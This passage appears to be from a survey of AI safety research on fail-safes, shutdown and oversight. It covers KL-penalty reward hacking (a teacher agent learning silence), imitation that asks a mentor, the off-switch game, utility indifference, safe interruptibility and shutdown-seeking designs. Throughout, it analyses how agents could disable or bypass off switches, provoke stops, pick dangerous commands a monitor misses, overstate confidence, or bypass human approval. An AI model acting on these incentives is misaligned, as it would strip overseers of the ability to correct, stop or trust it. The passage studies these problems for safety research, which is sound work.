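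Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In a pinball game, the score rewarded a trick that trapped the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. Agents that maximised the score exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better than these agents by the true measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The tests provide little evidence about larger systems, because they used five runs per method and only approximate copies of the demonstrators, but in these tasks the formal guarantee was a poor guide to where the method would help.

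### The KL penalty and unprecedented events

Language-model developers use a related method. They start with a base model that has learned to predict text, then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy β,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/β(a)).

Divergence is measured here in nats. If the base policy takes an action once in a million times and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. If the base policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules the action out. A quantilizer's divergence from its base policy is about ln(1/q), which is 4.6 nats when q is 0.01.

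This works well if β is the trusted policy itself. In practice, β is usually a model trained to imitate trusted people, and it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Suppose a company's engineers would never erase the backups, but a model imitating them gives erasing a probability of 1 in 10,000. A policy that always erases the backups is infinitely far from the engineers' policy but only 9.2 nats from the model's.

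Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, proved that this problem becomes severe in unprecedented situations. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person behaves and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. Let E be an event that has never happened before, and let v be any level of reward below the best achievable. Once E happens, some policy π earns more than v while staying close to the imitator ξ. Measured in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats), its divergence satisfies

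KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that specifies x. U is the reward function, and the last term applies K to the product of v and the probability that ξ gave to the history so far. The constant d covers a small amount of standard code. The formula does not depend on how safely the trusted person behaves.

The proof pairs every hypothesis about the person with a twin. Suppose one hypothesis predicts how the engineers will manage the servers. Its twin makes the same predictions until the start of 2027, then predicts that the engineers will do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the records from before 2027 equally well. The twin starts with less weight because its program is longer, but those records never reduce its weight further.

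If the twin's program is 300 bits longer, the twin has 2⁻³⁰⁰ times the weight of the original. An imitator that acted on its own predictions would almost never follow the twin, but a reward-seeking agent can adopt the twin's behaviour deliberately. The agent's total divergence from the imitator would then be about 208 nats, or about 0.0002 nats per action over a million actions, which is far too small for a per-action penalty to deter it.

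More training data hardly helps, because it rules out only events that have already happened, and simple new ones remain. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent could therefore behave well for a long time and then change its behavior when something new happened, without exceeding a moderately generous limit.

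They also considered whether KL is the wrong measure, and found that total variation distance, another common one, does worse. If that distance is limited, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the base policy is perfect.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The result is worrying mainly if nearly maximal reward requires something dangerous, such as taking control of the reward itself. The ideal imitator also cannot be run on a computer. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make people wary of systems that come closer to it.

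### The silent teacher

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, while an unmodified copy played the student. A separate program scored the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive they sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are pieces of words. The agent's total departure from the original model was limited to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

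An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages, and the student replied with empty messages too. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used very little, because a model that predicts text gives a high probability to a pattern continuing. The agent also switched from double to single spacing so that more empty replies would fit. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget on moving towards silence and succeeded only part of the time.

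A limit of 10 nats allows the agent to always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the base model that imitates it, as the theory predicts.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and chose the original model's teacher over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of cases and over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same total budget didn't make the agent more like the original model. Empty replies were about as common as in shorter conversations for the 10-nat agent and more common for the 20-nat agent, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch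 the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple behaviour within a tight limit. It does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, since silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. Silence was also not dangerous. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one because that agent had learned too little. Still, the agent found a strategy that nobody intended despite the tight limit, and a more capable agent should be better at finding such strategies.

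### An imitator that declines to act

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic base policy as the remedy. It comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

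The table gives an example with three plausible models of a server engineer.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Wait | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Delete the logs | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask the engineer | – | – | – | 10% |

If one of the models is exactly right about the engineer, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the engineer does. An action the engineer would never take gets zero probability, whatever the other models predict. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the engineer, which ordinary imitation does not guarantee. The models tend to disagree in new situations, so the imitator asks for help more often there.

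The designer controls how many models count as plausible. A larger set is more likely to include the right model, but its models disagree more, so the imitator asks more questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the imitator cannot keep asking at any fixed rate forever, because the cubes of its asking probabilities have a finite sum.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. A client leaves if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million possible models of the travel agent. It was run 20 times for 32,768 steps, most of which needed no recommendation. It asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and the researchers report that no client left. The right model was in the imitator's set from the start, which made the task much easier than imitating a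 real person.

For large systems, it is hard to compute the imitator at all, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. A designer could train several models and let the agent act only where they agree. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. Models trained on the same data may share a mistake. Staying close to human behaviour would also limit how far the agent could surpass humans.

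### Asking a mentor for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how often a cautious agent must ask for help. The agent faces a series of situations. In each, it can choose an action itself or ask a mentor, who demonstrates the right one. Every action carries some chance of an irreparable catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding one is the product of its chances at each step. The agent never learns how risky an action was.

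Regret in this setting is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one. Even with this assumption, they prove that in general an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help at a substantial rate or, in the worst case, is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

For example, suppose a million decisions are spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation. In each kind, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, and learning which is safe in one kind doesn't help in the others. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times can learn the safe action for at most 1,000 kinds. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and gets about half of them wrong, which means about 450,000 wrong decisions. Its chance of avoiding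 catastrophe throughout is about e⁻¹¹·²⁵, or 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

Much better guarantees are possible if the mentor's policy is learnable. One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the possible policies include every combination of answers. If it is finite, and new situations are not concentrated too heavily in a small region, the agent can use answers in some situations to learn something about the others. Both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks then approach zero as the number of steps grows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also cover situations that arrive in the worst possible order, under a stricter condition.

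Their algorithm repeats a few operations:

1. It chooses one of many candidate policies, favouring those that have matched the mentor's answers.
2. It finds the action that this policy recommends.
3. If the mentor has never demonstrated that action in a sufficiently similar situation, it asks. Otherwise it takes the action.
4. It also asks at random from time to time and uses the answers to update its preferences among the policies.

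Learning the mentor's policy keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps the cost of each mistake low.

That result concerned only avoiding catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended it to an agent that also has to do a useful job, in a world that nobody can reset and where its actions can have permanent effects. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent on its own can't tell which is which without trying one. They proved that if the agent can ask a mentor for help, then under similar learning assumptions, its average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero.

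The asking rate can approach zero extremely slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the 2025 bound on the rate shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, after a million steps the bound is 3% for n = 1, 53% for n = 10 and 93% for n = 100. Reducing it to 1% for n = 10 would take 10⁴⁴ steps. An agent may ask far less often than the bound allows, and the researchers expect that starting with recorded examples would help considerably. But they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it must measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Today's detectors of unfamiliar inputs cannot do that reliably.

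### Mentors, base policies and honest uncertainty

All these guarantees are relative to somebody's conduct. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in one year out of a hundred, an agent that performs nearly as well might too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe at a task, it may be better not to use AI for it. That would rule out some of the work people most want advanced AI to do, such as managing a program too complicated for any engineer to understand.

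The theorems also assume a mentor who has a fixed policy and answers immediately. Real people get tired, and an unprecedented event can make every copy of an agent ask for help at the same time, as the San Francisco blackout did with Waymo's cars. But demonstrating an action requires the mentor to think about what to do, so it should be safer than approving the agent's proposal, which Claude Code users learned to do almost automatically.

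For Cohen and colleagues, a base policy can be trusted if the people it imitates would never cause the particular harm in question. A company could check this for a few hundred engineers with a good record, but not for a language model that has learned from text by millions of strangers, some of whom describe fraud or sabotage in detail. Keeping an agent close to such a model preserves whatever harmful behaviour the model has learned to predict. A quantilizer has the same weakness and can make that behaviour 1/q times as likely.

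The assumption about uncertainty is the hardest to satisfy for a system more capable than its monitors. In the theorems, a fixed formula determines when the agent asks for help, based on disagreement between models or distance from earlier examples, and the reward-seeking part of the agent has no influence over that formula. A company might instead let its AI agent judge when it is unsure, since the agent knows the most about its task. An agent that gets more reward for finishing tasks without interruption could then learn to report unwarranted confidence. This would be a strategic failure even if the agent did not intend to deceive anyone.

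Putting the calculation in a separate program would restore the independence that Sha requires of a Simplex system. But a program much simpler than the agent may not recognise which of the agent's plans are new in a way that matters. The company could also occasionally question the mentor at random, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell do for learning, and compare the answers with what the agent was confidently about to do. This would reveal an agent that was often overconfident, but if the company checks one action in a hundred, a single disastrous action has a 99% chance of going ahead unchecked.

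## Whether the system has reason to preserve its own fail-safe

A reward for finishing tasks without interruption may also give an agent a reason to interfere with its fail-safe, because a stopped agent finishes nothing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that, for almost any objective, a system that chooses whatever best achieves it has to avoid shutdown if shutdown would prevent success. Such a system "prefers" an option only in the sense that the option scores higher by the system's own measure.

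### Avoiding, disabling and provoking a stop

A system could avoid the trigger, disable the switch, or set off the trigger on purpose. Its best choice depends on how its objective scores being stopped. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a job on a company's servers, and the fail-safe has a 10% chance of stopping it first. The table shows its expected score for four courses of action.

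| Course of action | Chance of a stop | Score if a stop is worth 0 | Score if a stop is worth 100 | Score if a stop is worth 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the fail-safe alone | 10% | 90 | 100 | 105 |
| Take a slower route that the monitor rarely flags (costs 4 points) | 2% | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| Disable the switch (costs 1 point) | 0% | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Provoke a stop (costs 5 points) | 100% | −5 | 95 | 145 |

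An agent that maximizes reward leaves its fail-safe alone only when being stopped and finishing the job earn about the same reward. If being stopped earns nothing, the agent scores highest by disabling the switch, and if it earns more than finishing the job, the agent scores highest by provoking a stop.

A designer may want an agent to avoid triggering the fail-safe, as when the agent gives up dangerous commands because the monitor blocks them. But the agent has the same incentive to use an equally dangerous command that the monitor does not detect. Disabling the switch also removes the protection against every later fault, including faults unrelated to the agent's objective.

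In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. They wanted such a system to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and to make sure that any new agents it created would also obey the button. They noted that getting a system to cooperate is a problem only when it is general and autonomous enough to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the people in charge.

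### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed giving the system a reason to keep its off switch by making it uncertain about its objective. In their game, a robot tries to maximise value for a human but doesn't know exactly what she values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. Switching off is worth zero.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. Acting at once has an expected value of

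0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5.

If the human never makes a mistake, she approves the action when it is good and refuses when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the robot prefers to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Her refusal is useful to the robot because it is evidence that the action would have been a mistake. A shutdown caused by lightning would provide no such evidence, so the robot would have a reason to prevent it.

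Now suppose the human errs 10% of the time in either direction. She approves a good action with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, so deferring is worth

0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45.

That is slightly less than 8.5, so the robot acts without asking. The break-even error rate is about 9.5%. HSE usually assumes that an operator fails one time in ten, which would put the human's error rate slightly above break-even.

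The more confident the robot is, the less human error it tolerates, as the next table shows for the same gains and losses.

| Robot's estimate that the action is harmful | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an infallible human | Highest error rate at which deferring is still best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a system's choice whether to preserve its fail-safe as a comparison between its confidence in its own judgement and its confidence in the human's. A system more capable than its monitors may often be justified in trusting its own judgement more, which would weaken its reason to preserve the fail-safe.

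Careless approval makes oversight useless but doesn't give the system a reason to escape it, as unnecessary refusals do. In the first example, if the human wrongly refuses a fraction f of good actions and wrongly approves a fraction m of bad ones, deferring is better than acting directly when 1 − m > 9.5 × f. If she approves everything, the robot does no worse by deferring, because the result is the same as acting. If she catches only 13.6% of bad actions, as the testers of Claude Code did, she is still worth consulting if she wrongly refuses fewer than about 1.4% of good ones.

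Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a system should sometimes ignore a human, and give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. They also found that designers can't secure deference simply by making the system very uncertain. A system with exaggerated doubts proposes worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. Their model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They point out that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

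### Errors, misleading signals and private information

Later work examined what happens when the game's other assumptions fail. Carey (2017) considered programming errors in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a general framework in which a system learns a human's objective by observing her. In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, but one system in ten has a sign error that makes −50 look like +54. The faulty system doesn't know that it may be faulty. It expects the action to be beneficial whatever her preferences turn out to be, so no instruction from her can change its decision. The bad case and the error coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the largest possible gain.

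Adding a shutdown button did not help while the system could decide whether to obey it. Hard-coding the system to obey gave the human a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty system bypassed the point where the button took effect when it could. Carey argued that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small verified component, as the fallback in a Simplex system does, because people need the mechanism most when the rest of the design has failed.

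*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how little human error it takes to remove an assistant's reason to defer, even without a programming mistake. In its example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without deferring to her. It might still listen to her opinion, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

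In Neth's model, the human is as likely to err when the stakes are high as when they are low, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their assumption is reasonable for a clear choice, but less so when a plan is too complicated for the human to assess. Neth's broader criticism is harder to answer. The game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but whether the system defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to specify. Neth adds that some systems might avoid information altogether, for instance if they give extra weight to the worst case or are unsure that they will reason correctly from what they learn.

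A perfectly rational human may not be enough either if the system knows things she doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant with some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

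| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the other code, the average rises to 1.75, because running the version 1.0 code risks only a small loss. The human benefits here when the assistant bypasses her, so even a system that is entirely on her side may not reliably leave the decision to her.

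Garber and colleagues proved that the human can safely make every decision if the assistant tells her everything it knows. They also found cases in which limited communication, a better-informed human or a less informed assistant made the assistant defer less. A system much more capable than its overseer may be unable to explain everything relevant in a form the overseer can use.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

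Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, asked whether agents that defer individually also defer as a group. They first derived an exact condition for a single agent whose belief about an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It defers if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β),

where β measures how random the human's decisions are. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent defers as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

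They then considered two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. A marketing manager knows the true profits but chooses with some randomness. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would.

If the other campaign were cancelled, each agent would ask the manager, since asking is worth 0.49 and launching without asking is worth 0.48. When both campaigns are possible, asking carries a new risk, because the manager might run only the other one. The first agent therefore launches even if the second asks, since launching is worth 0.41 to it and asking is worth 0.39. The second agent then launches too, because launching is now worth 0.10 to it and asking is worth 0.03. By their own estimates, the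 first agent ends up with an expected profit of −0.10 and the second with 0.10, although each would expect about 0.4 if both asked.

Agrawal and colleagues proved that if the values of the agents' actions are simply added together, agents that defer individually also defer as a group, however many there are. But the guarantee fails with even small departures from addition, and the researchers report groups of such agents failing to defer under many other ways of combining the values.

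In the model, the agents choose once, simultaneously and without communicating, and the result in the example depends on a difference of only 0.02. If the agents could communicate, they might agree to wait. Still, a company that tested each agent separately would see both defer, and would have no warning of how they behave together.

### Utility indifference

A designer could try to make the system indifferent to being stopped, rather than give it a reason to want human judgement. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced this idea with a scenario in which someone has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives or the person, but an indifferent one would not.

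Soares and colleagues studied a system with one objective for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down once somebody presses a button. They proved that if the reward for shutdown is too low, the system will accept some cost to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the system will accept some cost to bring the press about. Indifference sets the compensation so that both cases are worth the same. If v is the value the system expects when nobody presses the button, and p is the chance of a press, its total expected value is

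(1 − p) × v + p × v = v.

In the middle column of the first table, being stopped is worth as much to the system as finishing the job. The chance that the stop button is pressed therefore doesn't affect the system's expected payoff, so the system gains nothing by changing that chance.

The same equation explains the main fault, which is that an indifferent system places no value on keeping the switch working. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the AI should also want the switch to keep working. If the switch breaks and the system would lose one point by repairing it, the system leaves it broken. Carey showed that an indifferent system may even dismantle the button. If the hardware would be slightly useful for something else, the system has a small reason to take it apart and no reason to leave it intact. It also has no reason to give the agents it creates a working switch.

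A system that is indifferent to being stopped also plans as though nobody will ever stop it. Because losses after a stop don't affect its score, it might start moving a database using a method that is fastest if uninterrupted but loses records if interrupted. Its off switch could then work perfectly and still leave the company in a state it can't recover from.

Carey found that making the system exactly indifferent to everything about the switch doesn't solve this, because its choice is then often undefined. Requiring it to defer to the human whenever it is indifferent would make it defer almost constantly, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous system.

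Designers might add penalties for disabling the switch or deceiving people. Soares and colleagues thought this unsatisfactory because the system would still have a reason to search for harmful actions that the penalties did not cover. They preferred a design that never ran such a search. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks objectives that protect human control above the task, and counts the off switch as working only if a human's command would turn the agent off. It proves that these objectives are enough to make the agent corrigible in a version of the game with private information. This directly addresses the neglect of the switch. But the proof assumes the agent has these objectives, and training may not produce such an agent.

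### Safe interruptibility

Repeated interruptions can teach a learning system to avoid whatever tends to precede them, even if it never reasons about its off switch. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 10 for a trip down the east aisle and 7 for a trip down the west aisle. Staff work in the east aisle, and half the time they stop the robot there, so it gets nothing. A robot that learns from its average reward values the east aisle at 5 and starts to avoid it, even though its operators only meant to keep people safe.

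In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns. They showed that some standard methods already have this property. One is Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s by moving it towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The important part is the maximum. The method assumes that the agent will take the best next action, whatever it actually does next. If staff force the warehouse robot to wait in the east aisle, Q-learning still values reaching that aisle at about 10, because driving on remains the best action there. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) puts it, such agents in effect disregard the possibility that someone will change their behaviour.

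A related method called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to modify Sarsa to prevent this.

The guarantee requires limits on how often interruptions happen, since the robot must sometimes complete the trip to learn what the trip is worth. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the guarantee also applies only to particular algorithms, and only in the limit as learning continues indefinitely. Safe interruptibility covers only what a system learns from its own interruptions. A system that learned about off switches another way, such as by reading about them, could still work out that a stop would prevent it from finishing its task.

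### Thornley's theorem and same-length preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that a broad class of agents will not leave a shutdown button alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem's six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
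3. It favours higher chances of outcomes that it likes more.
4. It doesn't care about shifts of probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
5. It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Suppose the agent can try to prevent a button press, leave the button alone, or try to press it, and the chance of a press is 1%, 10% or 90% respectively. The theorem implies that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects to follow a press, it will reliably try to cause one. Even a slight preference is enough when tampering has no downside for the agent.

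This result does not apply to an agent with no preference either way, and Thornley proposes training one. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra pound, but someone who finds the jobs too different to compare may still have no preference after the extra pound. The distinction matters because a tiny benefit from dismantling the switch is enough to sway an indifferent agent.

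Thornley's agent has preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. If it will stop at noon either way, it prefers completing ten tasks to completing five. But it has no preference between stopping at noon with five tasks done and stopping at three o'clock with ten done. It therefore has a reason to work well while it runs, but no reason to keep running longer.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 with simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the run longer. Their training method, called DReST, reduces the reward for run lengths that the agent has chosen often, so the agent learns to choose among the lengths at random. They measured "neutrality" by how evenly the agent chose among the lengths and "usefulness" by the share of available coins it collected for each length. According to Thorstad, the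 agents came close to the maximum on both. The agents had very few ways to affect how long they ran, so the results provide only limited evidence about an agent that manages servers.

### A system that wants to shut down

Shutdown-seeking designs reverse the original argument. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. Its designers put shutdown out of easy reach and offer it in exchange for useful work. If they are worried about hacking, they can keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. An AI that can't break the lock has to work for access, while one that can will open the safe and shut itself down, so the lock acts as a tripwire for dangerous hacking ability.

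Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is also easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as computing use below a certain level. And it has a natural end, because an AI that has shut down makes no further effort. But an AI that must make at least 1,000 paperclips can never be completely certain it has succeeded, so it may go on making and counting them.

Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes (confined software environments), with a shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can escape it, while the outer one is as strong as possible. Designers might also set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits, so that an AI that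 gained unrestricted internet access could achieve its primary goal at once.

Soares and colleagues warned that a system that values shutdown highly but can't press the button itself may deliberately cause harm to persuade people to press it. In the first table, provoking a stop is by far the system's best choice when a stop is worth 150.

Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks. They argue that an AI that tried to overpower people before shutting down would risk failure, so a direct attempt at shutdown would be more reliable. People who noticed an attempt to overpower them could also let the AI shut down, which would limit the damage if they noticed in time. But this would also give the AI what it wanted, so threatening people could become the easiest way for it to get shut down. Operators could remove that incentive by granting every polite request for shutdown,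 but then the AI would no longer have to work to earn it.

The goal can go wrong in other ways. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI might value pressing the shutdown button rather than being shut down, and disable the button so it could keep pressing it. An AI that expected only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences for the time it was off. One that regarded its copies as part of itself might try to destroy them all.

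Conitzer lists four assumptions under which the design would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI. First, any set of abilities that makes an AI dangerous must exceed a weaker set that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox. Second, before building a stronger system, developers must test one that can escape the inner sandbox but is not yet dangerous. Third, that system must press the button immediately. Fourth, the developers must then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The last may be the hardest to secure, because a company whose product keeps shutting itself down has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. An AI might also find its way out only after years of useful work, when people have come to depend on it.

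### Thorstad's objections

When writers warn that AI could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), they often face the reply that people could switch a dangerous AI off. They answer that it is hard to design a capable agent that would accept shutdown. Thorstad argues that this answer works only if it is hard to design one that would accept a request to shut down when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe. Neither the informal argument nor the theorems establish this without further premises.

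The informal argument shows that survival helps an agent achieve many individual goals. But an agent may have several goals, and some, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with avoiding shutdown. The argument therefore can't establish what the agent will do without assuming which goals it has and how it weighs them. An existential catastrophe would frustrate many goals, so to conclude that the agent would cause one, the argument must also assume that the agent doesn't care about human welfare or that something else outweighs it.

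Thorstad accepts most of Thornley's conditions for the sake of argument, but objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. He argues that a request can change an agent's decision because it is evidence that continuing would be harmful, especially if people explain how serious the danger is. An agent that cares about human preferences may also object to the mere act of ignoring a request, which violates the sixth condition. Thornley argues that it would be hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that sometimes failing to do what people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

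He also criticises a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about agents in situations not covered in training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. From each reward function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they could construct others that favour continuing, by swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. If there are nine such states, shutdown has at most about a one in ten chance of being favoured. Thorstad finds the assumption about learned reward functions implausible because modern systems generalise. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never met one.

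Finally, Thorstad argues that exaggerating the problem leads to remedies with serious drawbacks. In one of his examples, an agent can let a run end after two steps or press a button that extends it to five. Suppose the short run yields one coin and the long run yields 99. An ordinary agent chooses the long run, while a perfectly neutral agent chooses between the two at random and averages 50 coins. The loss has no upper limit, since the long run could offer any number of coins. The neutral agent still gets a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which only covers how well an agent does within each run length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

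### Replies to Thorstad

Defenders of the shutdown argument can accept much of this criticism and still regard the problem as serious. Thorstad shows that the arguments don't establish a high risk of existential catastrophe. But a company that relies on a fail-safe default needs grounds for believing that its system has no reason to defeat the fail-safe, and finding a gap in the argument that it has one doesn't provide those grounds. The fail-safe also has to work in much smaller emergencies, such as the deletion of a customer database, where the agent's other goals might not count heavily against continuing.

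His point about requests depends on how much the system trusts them. Neth's example shows that a confident system may treat a refusal as a mistake, and the same could happen with a warning. Thorstad's case is strongest when a person gives an urgent request with good reasons. An automatic trigger usually provides much less information. If only 1% of a monitor's alarms are real, an agent that knows this and nothing else about the alarm would value continuing an action worth +10 or −20 at

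0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7.

Stopping would be the better choice only if the possible harm exceeded 990. A system that shared its operators' values completely but weighed the harm less heavily than they did could therefore have a reason to override the fail-safe. Reducing false alarms would weaken that reason and save the operators time.

Thorstad and Thornley both accept that an agent that objects to tampering with its button would escape the theorem, but they disagree about whether developers can reliably produce one. Thorstad expects agents to generalise from what they learn about human preferences, while Thornley thinks it would be hard to train a dependable aversion to tampering. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that human override is a disadvantage to a system whatever its goal, but it allows a similar exception for a system that has well-founded uncertainty about its objective and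 correctly models humans as the source of that objective. Much then depends on whether deference learned in training carries over to new situations.

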